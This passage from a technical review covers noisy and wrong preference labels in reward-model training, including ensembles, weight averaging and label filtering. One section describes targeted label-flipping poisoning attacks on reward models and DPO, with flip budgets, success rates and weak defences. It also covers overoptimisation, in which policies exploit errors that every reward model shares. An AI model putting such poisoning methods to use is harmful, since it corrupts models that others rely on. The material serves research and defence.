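These are good results for ensembles, but the setting favoured them. The models trained for five passes over the data instead of the usual one, so there were probably more memorised flips to average away. The experiment also compared the ensembles with an ordinary reward model, but not with a single model trained on a loss that allows for flips, which would have taken a fifth of the compute.

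### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human labels without adding flips, were less optimistic. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, with different seeds, so that they could compare ensembles whose members share a pretrained network with ensembles whose members do not.

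The table gives results for the largest size, 3 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the selected response above one the original language model generated without selection.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
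| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The second and third rows show the kind of ensemble that Coste and colleagues used. It gained two to three points with the mean and less with the minimum. Using different pretraining seeds roughly doubled the gain on summaries. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more, even though all the models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Two models from different runs picked the same summary out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that shared a pretrained network.

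Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior overall, while Coste and colleagues found that it prevented overoptimisation where the mean did not. This is probably because cautious rules help when individual members make large errors. Coste and colleagues used small models, and a quarter of their labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues also found the cautious rules slightly better on summaries with their smallest models. So the minimum or a variance penalty may be worth using at high flip rates but not at low ones, though neither group varied the flip rate to find where the change occurs.

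The more serious finding is that no rule can remove some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the dialogue responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble shared the same tendency in each case, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

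Random flips can make a reward model rely more on crude signals such as lists or length, although they do not train it to prefer lists. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score rose with the flip rate. If every member relies more on length as the labels get noisier, part of the damage from random flips is common to all of them and remains in the ensemble. The evaluation can also miss this shared error. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, a language model that had not seen the preference data detected more overoptimisation than the larger reward model, which had trained on the same preferences as the ensemble.

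Later results are consistent with this, although few involve added flips. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), averaging five or twenty reward models that differed only in their starting values brought no benefit. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) found that combining two independently trained reward models raised accuracy on RewardBench slightly, from 66.5% to 68.8%.

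Much of the later work tries to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) puts ten final layers of 2,048 weights each on top of one language model and trains them on identical data. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of such final layers were easier to exploit than ensembles whose members also had small sets of their own weights inside the network. This is the expected result if the shared part of the network produces shared errors.

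The claim that a few reward models are somewhat better than one has held up fairly well. The stronger claim in Coste and colleagues' abstract, that cautious rules "practically" eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, has not held for human labels.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their corresponding weights to get one model. This works only because the shared starting point keeps the models close to each other. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

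To see how this affects flipped labels, they flipped 25% of the training labels in a summarisation data set and trained two reward models on it, each seeing the data in a different order. On the flipped pairs, the models agreed with the wrong label about 45% to 49% of the time. Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind was roughly 77%. A model that ignored the flips and had that accuracy would agree with only 23% of the wrong labels, so about half of the agreement came from memorisation.

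Averaging the two models' scores kept most of what they had memorised. Averaging their weights reduced the agreement with wrong labels by up to a few percentage points. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which the first layer selects features of the input and the second turns them into a score. Suppose a training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs leaves the feature with a strength proportional to p. Averaging their weights shrinks the feature in both layers, so its strength is proportional to p². A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full strength under both methods. A feature that fits a few flipped labels and appears in a fifth of runs keeps 20% of its strength under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging.

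The practical difference was much smaller than the theory suggests. On summaries from other language models, the two reward models and all their combinations had accuracies between roughly 70.8% and 71.6% when a quarter of the labels were flipped, compared with about 75.8% to 76.5% in the corresponding experiment without flips. The flips lowered accuracy by around five points, and combining two models by either method recovered less than one point. The models' lead over guessing shrank by about 19%, close to what Wu's figures for a single DeBERTa model at 20% and 30% flips would suggest.

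Small differences in accuracy can matter more once something optimises against the scores. In both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning with 25% corrupted labels, averaging the weights of two models gave better results than averaging their scores, and averaging the weights of six did better still. Ramé and colleagues did not test averaging the scores of six models because it required too much compute, so only the two-model comparison is fair.

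Coste and colleagues found that the mean of five reward models beat a single model when 25% of labels were wrong, so Ramé and colleagues' claim that averaging score predictions fails to improve robustness to label noise is too strong. But optimising against the mean still led to overoptimisation, which is consistent with memorised flips remaining in the average.

By the same argument, weight averaging does not remove errors that every run shares, such as learning that longer summaries are better, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot combine models from different pretraining runs, which provided the most useful diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

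### Using the members to find wrong labels

An ensemble can also vote on which labels to discard. Brodley and Friedl (1999) proposed two filters for classification data. One discards a training example if a majority of the members misclassify it, and the more cautious one does so only if all of them do. The choice of filter matters for reward models because even good ones often disagree with correct labels. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are flipped and three members each judge 70% of pairs correctly, with independent errors.

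| Rule for discarding | Flipped labels removed | Correct labels removed | Flip rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority disagrees with the label | 1,568 | 1,728 | 6.4% |
| All three disagree with the label | 686 | 216 | 14.4% |

The majority rule cleans the data better but removes more correct labels than wrong ones. The errors of real ensemble members are not independent, so most of the correct labels that the filter removes are ones that could have corrected a shared mistake.

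Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied a similar idea to HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged each pair's reward margin across the models, which they call the pair's preference strength. A negative value means the models, on average, gave a higher reward to the response the rater rejected. About a quarter of the training pairs had negative values, even though the models had trained on those labels.

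To check whether these labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the original ones on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing every label in the lowest group would therefore raise agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%.

Reward models trained only on the weakest 20% of training pairs did worse than guessing. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels of these pairs, the models performed much better. Models trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. For pairs that were suspect but not clearly wrong, they used label smoothing, which treats a label as, say, 90% likely to be right so that the model does not fit it too closely.

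Reward models trained on the corrected data made reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting language models considerably less harmful, and somewhat more helpful, than one trained on the original labels. On the original validation labels, however, the uncorrected reward model did better. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to noise, which is plausible but depends on GPT-4 being right where it disagrees with the raters. If the ten reward models and GPT-4 favour responses that a minority of raters dislike, the method treats those raters' honest labels as errors and flips them.

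The success of reversing weak labels seems to conflict with Wu's finding, on the same data set, that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins reduced the average margin almost to zero. Two differences may explain this. A margin near zero means the two responses were nearly tied, whereas the weakest pairs here had labels that contradicted the ensemble's scores. Wu also measured the result against the original test labels, while Wang and colleagues used GPT-4's labels in their analysis.

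All the wrong labels in this study occurred naturally. The study does show that a seed ensemble can identify labels that another judge also rejects. But Wang and colleagues did not compare ten models with one, so it remains unclear how much the ensemble helped.

### Two models that select each other's data

Zhang and colleagues deliberately flipped labels to test a filtering method called Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models at the same time. For each small batch of preference pairs, each model computes its loss on every pair and selects the pairs with the lowest loss for the other model to train on. With 40% of labels flipped, each model selects 70% of the batch. This exchange is meant to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes, which could happen if it selected its own training data. The method also uses a curriculum that sorts the pairs by reward margin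 before each pass through the data, so that training goes from easy pairs to hard ones.

The main result is a gain of 9.94 points on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. The table shows where this gain comes from, with figures as percentages of RewardBench comparisons. Every model is a Llama-3B trained on HH-RLHF.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Curriculum only | Exchange only | Both |
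|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| 20% | 65.8 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| 40% | 64.4 | 71.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 |

The ordinary model lost only 2.1 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, so at most 2.1 of the 9.94 points can come from repairing that damage. The gain without any added flips was larger, at 11.1 points. Some of that may come from removing errors already in HH-RLHF, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But the full method lost 3.3 points when flips rose from 0% to 40%, slightly more than the ordinary model did. A single model trained with the curriculum, without discarding anything, achieved 7.1 of the 9.94 points.

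On other data, the method did protect against flips. With 40% of the UltraFeedback comparisons flipped, the ordinary model's RewardBench score fell by 5.2 points and the collaborative model's by 2.5. With Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated data set, the scores fell by 23.3 and 16.7 points. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the collaborative model's advantage at 40% flips was only 1.1 points for HH-RLHF and 1.5 for UltraFeedback, which is closer to what the earlier ensemble experiments would suggest.

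A more direct measure is how well each method finds the flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these pairs, 83% had flipped labels with the collaborative method and 78% with an ordinary reward model, compared with the 40% expected from random selection. Discarding these pairs would reduce the flip rate among the rest to about 11% with the collaborative method and 15% with the ordinary model. One model's loss therefore already detects random flips well, and adding a second model improves detection moderately.

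Which model selects the training data seems to matter more than flip detection alone would suggest. With 40% of labels flipped, a single model that filtered its own batches reached 67.6% on RewardBench, almost five points below two models that exchanged their selections without a curriculum. With no labels flipped, averaging two separately trained models also helped much less than the exchange did. So if a developer can train two reward models, letting each choose data for the other may work better than combining their scores, at least when flips are random.

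### Why scattered errors are the easy case

Combining the members' scores and filtering out suspect labels both rely on wrong labels being scattered. A randomly flipped pair contradicts most of the pairs that resemble it. A model usually learns the pattern that most labels support first, and it can fit the flipped pair only by learning some peculiarity of that pair. Which peculiarity it learns depends partly on the random seed, so the members' scores differ on similar responses, and averaging the scores or penalizing their variance can reduce the error. Until the model fits the flipped pair, its loss on that pair is high, so a filter can find it.

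If wrong labels are consistent, for example because all raters favour longer answers, the errors form a simple pattern that every ensemble member learns early. The members then agree with each other and have low loss on the wrong labels, so neither variance nor loss can be used to detect the errors.

A filter can make such errors worse. Suppose 100 similar pairs bear on one question and 40 of their labels are wrong. The ensemble members learn the correct answer, and a filter that discards every label they reject leaves the 60 correct pairs. If 60 labels are wrong, the members learn the wrong answer and the same filter discards the 40 correct labels, which raises the flip rate in the group from 60% to 100%. Reversing the rejected labels, as Wang and colleagues do, would make all 100 wrong. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip would try to make most of the labels in a group wrong,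 while random flips at rates below one half rarely do so in a group of that size.

### Resampling and boosting

Several studies have trained reward models on resampled data without testing flipped labels. Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) used their method with simulated preferences. In the closest study for language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability, separately for each ensemble member. About half of the members would therefore train on any given flipped label, compared with 63% in standard bagging. They fine-tuned all members from one pretrained language model and gave each a different random final layer.

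Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement among the members reveals where they are wrong. When another reward model supplied the true preference probabilities, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Resampling seemed to raise the correlation, but the increase was not significant. Choosing comparisons on which the members disagreed was no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that members fine-tuned from one language model are too similar, and a later comparison of pretraining seeds by Eisenstein and colleagues supports this.

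Bagging is unlikely to help reward models as much as it helps trees, since a fine-tuned language model is probably much more stable than a fully grown tree. Even training on entirely separate data may not produce much disagreement. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five models from the same language model, each on a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. On held-out pairs, the variance of their predicted probabilities of preferring one response averaged 0.0067, a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The labels contained no added flips, so this result does not measure how much training on separate data would help against them.

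Bagging has an advantage in finding wrong labels, which these studies did not use. About 37% of the members never train on a given pair, so they can judge its label without having memorised it. In an ensemble of ten, three or four members on average could vote on each label this way. Christiano and colleagues held out a 1/e share of the data for each reward model, but used it to check for overfitting. Wang and colleagues' ten models had all trained on every label they judged, so they probably missed some of the wrong ones.

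None of the neural ensembles described here uses boosting, and the collaborative method of Zhang and colleagues does nearly the opposite. AdaBoost gives more weight to examples that earlier members got wrong, while each of the two reward models in the collaborative method passes the other only the pairs it fits easily. Like BrownBoost and RobustBoost, the method abandons examples that look too hard to fit and needs an estimate of how many to abandon. With 40% of labels flipped, discarding 30% of each batch gave 74.4% on RewardBench, and discarding 10% or 40% gave about 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the flip rate by having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the data.

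## Experiments with targeted flips of preference labels

Wu and colleagues measured how many preference labels an attacker must flip to make a reward model score a chosen target response above the others (promotion) or below them (demotion). They defined success as the share of other responses that the target outscores after promotion, or scores below after demotion. They tested the hardest targets, so the attacker had to promote the response that a reward model trained on the original labels scored lowest, or demote the one it scored highest.

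### Ninety labels out of 30,000

In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues started from the language model LLaMA-7B and trained a reward model on 30,000 comparisons in which raters had judged which of two answers was less harmful. Flipping 90 of the labels (0.3%) gave a 100% success rate for both promotion and demotion, and hardly changed accuracy on test pairs.

They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning against the attacked reward model, this time with a randomly chosen target. Without an attack, the language model chose the target response less than 1% of the time. It chose the target 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

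Wu and colleagues ran the language model experiment only once because of its cost, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between runs. The data set also made the attack easier because it covers a fairly limited set of prompts and responses. Many responses are identical or nearly so, and the attacker could find many pairs relevant to the target. Wu and colleagues consider this a key reason for the result. A data set with less repetition might be harder to attack.

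Their other experiments, on product reviews, simulated robots (Hopper, Reacher and Walker) and Atari games, gave weaker results. They repeated each of these five times. The table shows the best promotion attack in each case.

| Data | Labels flipped | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
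| Hopper | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

Demotion was often easier. On Hopper it succeeded almost completely with 1% of the labels flipped.

The percentages make the language model look more exceptional than it was, because the data sets differ so much in size. The product reviews had 4,500 training pairs, so a 5% budget is 225 labels. The robot experiments used about 1,250 pairs each, so 10% is about 125 labels. The attack on the safety data needed 90. The budgets for the successful attacks are therefore of the same order of magnitude when counted in labels. The number of labels also determines how much an attacker has to pay to bribe raters or open fake accounts.

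On the product reviews, the attacker had to flip twice as many labels to succeed against the linear model as against the neural network, although the two were almost equally accurate on test pairs (91.5% for the linear model and 92.3% for the network). The network reproduced every label in its training data, while the linear model reproduced 92.3%. A model that can fit every label can also change its score for one response without changing its scores for the others, which is what the attacker wants.

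### The local flip rate

So few flips can be enough because they are concentrated on the target. Suppose that 60 of 30,000 preference pairs concern the target, and an attacker flips 45 of them. This flips only 0.15% of all the labels but 75% of those for the target. A reward model that learns to match this 75% share will score the wrong response higher by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10.

Collecting more data on other subjects does not help. Another 270,000 unrelated pairs would reduce the overall flip rate to 0.015% but leave the local rate at 75%.

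Wu and colleagues did not report local flip rates, so this explanation of their result is an inference. It is consistent with the role they give to near-identical responses and with the small loss of accuracy, since few test pairs would concern the target.

### Broader aims need larger budgets

Changing a general habit of the language model involves flipping far more pairs. Four of the same researchers studied such an attack, called RankPoison, in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). (This Wang did not lead the study that used ten reward models to find wrong labels.) The attack flipped 5% of the labels in a larger version of the safety data to make a language model write longer answers while staying harmless. *RLHFPoison* compared RankPoison with a method it calls "Random Flip", and also tested removing the 5% of pairs with the highest loss before training the final reward model.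 Lengths are in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes.

| Measure | Original labels | "Random Flip" | RankPoison | RankPoison, high-loss pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers longer than with original labels | – | 57.1% | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Average answer length | 63 | 74 | 86 | 77 |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

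The "Random Flip" method chooses randomly only among pairs in which the shorter response won, so every flip favours length. If 42% of the labels favoured the longer response, flipping 5% of all labels at random would raise that share to 42.8%, while flipping 5% of all labels in favour of length would raise it to 47%. The difference between targeted and truly random flips is therefore probably larger than the difference between 73.1% and 57.1%. With only 1% of labels flipped, RankPoison was no better than the comparison method.

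In another test, the flips favoured responses with more exclamation marks. With 5% of labels flipped, exclamation marks appeared in 76.3% of the final language model's responses, compared with 1.7% without the attack. Exclamation marks are rare, so most pairs probably don't differ in them, and flipping 5% of all labels may have flipped a large share of the labels on pairs that do.

Making a model harmful on all subjects takes many more flips. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, attacked direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with a score based on how much more likely the model makes a response than it was before training. On 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness, flipping a chosen 25% of the labels did as much damage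 as flipping 50% at random. (The paper's better-known figure of 0.5% is for attacks that also insert a trigger phrase into the prompts.)

Randomly flipping 50% of the labels removes all information about which response is less harmful. The attacker destroyed the value of the data with half as many flips. Every pair in this data set bears on harmlessness, so the local flip rate was also 25%. An attacker does not always need to flip a majority of the labels, because some pairs influence training more than others. If a quarter of the pairs supply half of the training signal, reversing them cancels the other half. The local flip rate counts all pairs equally, so it can understate an attack on the most influential ones.

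In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger attacker who adds new preference pairs instead of flipping existing labels. They added pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original data so that a language model would praise or criticise a chosen company, group or cause. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs did not change, but the attacked reward models preferred the attacker's responses to good ordinary ones in 80% to 95% of comparisons. After up to three rounds of best-of-32 selection and training on the selected responses, the attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of subject and sentiment.

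Their analysis also suggests that an attack on the reward model alone would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the subject in more than about 5% of its responses, since selection cannot favour responses that the model never writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest using different data sources for the reward model and for the language model's fine-tuning.

### The smallest budget that can work

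The number of flips used in these experiments depends on how well the researchers chose them, and a better attacker might need fewer. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) look for the minimum number. They start with a reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. The labels affect the scores it learns only through one total for each feature. LLaMA-2-7B supplies 4,096 features, while HH-RLHF has 160,800 labelled pairs, so many different sets of labels lead to the same totals and the same reward model, and some of those sets contain fewer flips than others.

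Kusaka and colleagues used this to reduce the number of flips in RankPoison, and tested the result on three language models trained with DPO. On about 74,000 pairs of safety data, the share of flipped pairs fell from 5% to between 4.3% and 4.6%, and the attack lost little of its effect on average. On HH-RLHF the share fell to between 3.5% and 4.0%, but the attack also became weaker. Phi-3.5-mini's answers, for example, became 27% longer instead of 55%. On a data set of 3,820 pairs, with about as many pairs as features, the method did not reduce the number of flips. The original RankPoison attacks therefore used somewhat more flips than necessary, but these results do not suggest that they used far more.

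The theory also shows that adding features to a fixed set cannot lower the minimum budget. Training the features along with the weights cannot raise it, at least if an attack counts as successful whenever the target scores are among the best fits to the data. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that a linear model was harder to attack than a neural network.

A defender would rather know which budgets are too small. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove such a result for DPO with fixed features. In this setting, flipping a label adds a constant vector to the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model. To make training settle on the attacker's model, the flips must cancel the total push of the correct labels against it. If G is the size of that push, B the largest effect of a single flip and μ the greatest similarity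 in direction between the effects of any two flips, no attack with K flips can succeed exactly when

G² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

With K = 100, flips with unrelated effects (μ = 0) can cancel a push of at most 10B. The limit rises to 46B with μ = 0.2 and to 100B with μ = 1. Concentrating flips on similar pairs is therefore much more efficient than scattering them. Correct labels about the target also matter, because each one adds to the push that the attacker has to cancel.

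The result is a weak guarantee in practice. μ is the greatest similarity between any two pairs, so one near-duplicate in a large data set brings it close to 1, and the limit then grows in proportion to K. The experiments were also small. In one, Yang and colleagues flipped the labels of seven of 50 pairs, and their algorithms recovered all seven flips. This supports the mathematics but does not show what budget an attacker would need against a full-sized language model.

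### Defences for a single model

Wu and colleagues tested four defences:

- Spectral outlier removal discards pairs whose embeddings stand out from the rest.
- Meta-Sift trains models repeatedly to find a clean subset of the data.
- Loss-based removal trains a model, discards the pairs with the highest loss and trains again.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and then uses Bayesian inference to reduce the damage that the noise does.

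The language model experiment left out Meta-Sift because it needed too much computation at that scale. None of the other three defenses had a significant effect, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. ALIBI did better in other experiments. On the product reviews with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion to about 40%. It also helped on Hopper, Walker and the Atari games, but not on Reacher.

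Spectral filtering probably fails because flipping a label doesn't change any text. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that it failed even when the attacker had inserted a trigger phrase into 5% of the prompts.

Loss-based removal finds random flips well, but it tends to discard the correct labels wherever flipped ones form a local majority. Small attacks are also hard to filter out, because many other pairs can have high losses. Wu and colleagues removed one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, which would be 135 pairs for a budget of 90 flips. On the larger version of the safety data, reward models disagreed with about 30% of the test labels. At that rate, about 9,000 of 30,000 pairs would contradict the model, so removing 135 would miss most of the attacker's flips unless they had exceptionally high losses.

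Removing high-loss pairs had more effect on RankPoison, which flipped 5% of the labels, but it still undid less than half of the increase in answer length. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, presumably because the removed pairs included correct labels that had taught the model to avoid harm.

ALIBI is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one label can change the trained model. It does not try to identify flipped labels. The protection weakens when many labels push the model in the same direction. If one label can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, then 45 labels together can change it by a factor of up to e^4.5, or about 90.

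Another approach is to remove the pairs that would do the most damage if their labels had been flipped. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) measure this damage by the distance between the two responses' features. This distance doesn't depend on the label, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping labels. They tested both removing these pairs and reducing their weight, with 48,000 of 160,000 labels (30%) flipped.

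When the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs with the greatest potential damage, removing those pairs reduced the trained model's distance from a model trained on the original labels from 0.155 to 0.018. Lowering their weights instead reduced it to 0.064. The large reduction is as expected, since full removal discarded every flipped pair. The benefit was much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular target model, where full removal reduced the distance by 9.3% and lowering weights reduced it by 4.9%. In that comparison, both the defended and undefended models had an added penalty that kept them close to their starting point.

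The defender must also supply an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method discards useful data. Yang and colleagues found that both versions, with the penalty, improved on ordinary DPO at flip rates of 20% to 30%, but could do more harm than good at lower rates. In Wu and colleagues' safety data, the attack on one response required flipping 0.3% of the pairs. A defender who set the limit at 0.3% would remove only the 0.3% of pairs that could do the most damage, and these might not include the pairs about the target.

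*SAFER* (2025) instead proposes using interpretable features inside the reward model to find problematic labels. In principle, this could reveal that all the labels on one subject contradict the rest of the data, which a filter that checks pairs one at a time would miss.

### Why bagging should not help

Wu and colleagues did not test an ensemble, so the case against bagging relies on a calculation. In the invented example, a bootstrap sample contains on average 45 copies of flipped target pairs and 15 copies of correct ones, so the local flip rate stays at about 75%. The counts vary, but correct copies equal or outnumber flipped ones in only about one sample in 25,000.

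The next table varies the number of flips in the same example.

| Flipped labels among the 60 | Overall flip rate | Local flip rate | Samples in which flipped labels are the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05% | 25% | 0.002% |
| 25 | 0.08% | 42% | 9% |
| 30 | 0.10% | 50% | 47% |
| 35 | 0.12% | 58% | 89% |
| 45 | 0.15% | 75% | over 99.99% |

If each member follows the majority of its own sample, most members are wrong once the attacker has flipped 31 labels. A single model trained on all the data also goes wrong at 31 flips. With 35 flips, 11% of the members don't learn the wrong majority, but the others outvote them.

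Averaging scores does no better. With 45 flips, a single model that fits the recorded share scores the wrong response 1.10 higher than the right one. Across bootstrap samples, that lead averages about 1.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. A cautious ensemble might subtract half the variance, which lowers the lead to 1.08. The lowest of five members' leads would average about 0.77, so the wrong response would still score higher.

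Real reward models do not simply count labels in separate groups, so the exact figures should not be taken literally. But the main point doesn't depend on the counting model. Resampling preserves every pair's expected weight, so on average it also preserves the feature totals in Kusaka and colleagues' analysis and the push of the flips in Yang and colleagues' analysis.

A seed ensemble has even less protection, because every member trains on all 45 flipped labels. Wu and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence of this, because their attacker did not know the random starting values of the model under attack. An attack that usually succeeds without this knowledge should also succeed against most members of a seed ensemble.

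Ensemble members built from different pretrained models might be harder to attack together. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the pairs with the most influence on Llama 2 7B were almost entirely different from those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs. Flips tuned to one model could therefore be inefficient against the others. But Wu and colleagues' attacks on the simulated robots worked almost as well when prepared on a different network, though the only difference was that it was half as wide. Several of their best attacks needed no access to the reward model. An attacker who flips most of the labels about a target doesn't rely on the peculiarities of any one model, and every member that learns from those labels is exposed.

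### What boosting would do with a cluster

A booster can fit a randomly flipped label only by isolating it from its neighbours. The 45 flipped labels in the example, however, agree with each other, so one new leaf containing the 60 target pairs would fit all 45.

AdaBoost would make a later tree more likely to form such a leaf. Suppose the first tree has learned only general rules, predicts the true preference for all 60 target pairs, and disagrees with 30% of the labels in the whole data set. The 45 flipped pairs then count as errors, so AdaBoost multiplies their weight by 1/(2 × 0.3) = 1.67 and the weight of the 15 correct pairs by 1/(2 × 0.7) = 0.71. The flipped pairs' share of the group's weight rises from 75% to 87.5%, and a second tree with the same results would raise it to 94%. When a later tree separates the group from the rest, almost all of the group's weight is on the wrong label.

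Once the trees have learned the wrong label, they misclassify the 15 correct pairs, so the weights shift back towards those pairs, but not far enough to reverse the outcome. AdaBoost's loss for the group is lowest at a score of ½ ln(45/15) = 0.55 in favour of the wrong label. With the logistic loss, as in XGBoost and LightGBM, gradient boosting's loss is lowest at 1.10, also in favour of the wrong label.

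The logistic loss limits the size of each pair's gradient, but the gradients from 45 flipped pairs still add up. If each flipped label contributes 0.82 and each correct one 0.18, as in the earlier example, the 45 flipped labels contribute 36.9 in total and the 15 correct ones 2.7. An ordinary neural reward model starts with the same imbalance.

In a group where three quarters of the recorded labels are wrong, BrownBoost and RobustBoost would not reliably help, because they are more likely to stop fitting the correct labels than the flipped ones. Vote-boosting would not give the flipped labels extra weight merely for contradicting earlier trees, but each tree would still learn from the recorded labels, most of which are wrong.

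Boosted trees could resist the flipped labels if they never separated the targeted group from the other pairs. A tree chooses its splits by their benefit over the whole data set, and 60 pairs out of 30,000 contribute little, so stopping early might end training before any tree isolates them. Large leaves could also keep the group from being isolated. If every leaf must hold at least 500 pairs, the 45 flipped labels make up at most 9% of any leaf. However, a model this coarse also cannot learn a real distinction that appears in only 60 pairs, such as that a common drug is dangerous in pregnancy. Because this protection would come from the size of the leaves, a single tree with equally large leaves would have it too.

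## What studies of raters show about careless and malicious labels

Wrong labels may be scattered or concentrated on one subject, depending on who supplies them. Studies can directly measure how often raters disagree, but how often they are wrong is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the right label was.

### Agreement and error in HH-RLHF

Researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF raters on about 63% of pairs. In Wu's study, 50 people recruited through the online platform Prolific each judged 20 pairs from the test set. Their choices matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

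Agreement alone does not determine the error rate. If two groups make independent errors at rates e₁ and e₂, they agree with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

The 63% agreement is consistent with researchers and raters each being wrong 24% of the time, as assumed earlier, but also with one group never being wrong and the other being wrong 37% of the time. If the HH-RLHF raters were wrong 24% of the time, Wu's participants must have been wrong about 38% of the time to agree with them so rarely.

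*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates automatically with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that contradict a trained model's predictions.

| Data set | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
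| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 1.4% |

The 39% for HH-RLHF probably overstates the share of flipped pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently judged each response separately. Labels judged this way can look wrong even when every comparison is right, because the better of two poor responses is still poor. Suppose quality is normally distributed and varies as much between prompts as between responses to the same prompt. Then a third of the preferred responses are worse than the overall average, and a third of the rejected ones are better. Cleanlab flags only confident contradictions, so this should inflate its count by less than a third, but it could still flag many samples when few labels are wrong.

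A low share of flags is not proof of good labels either, because this method misses errors that all raters share.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, 2025) used a different method and also found substantial noise in HH-RLHF. Removing the suspect labels improved the language models trained on the rest. Many labels in HH-RLHF are therefore probably wrong, but the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to well over 30%.

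Some wrong labels do not come from raters. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed which response the ratings favoured in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug by manual inspection months after the dataset's release.

### Why disagreement is not the same as error

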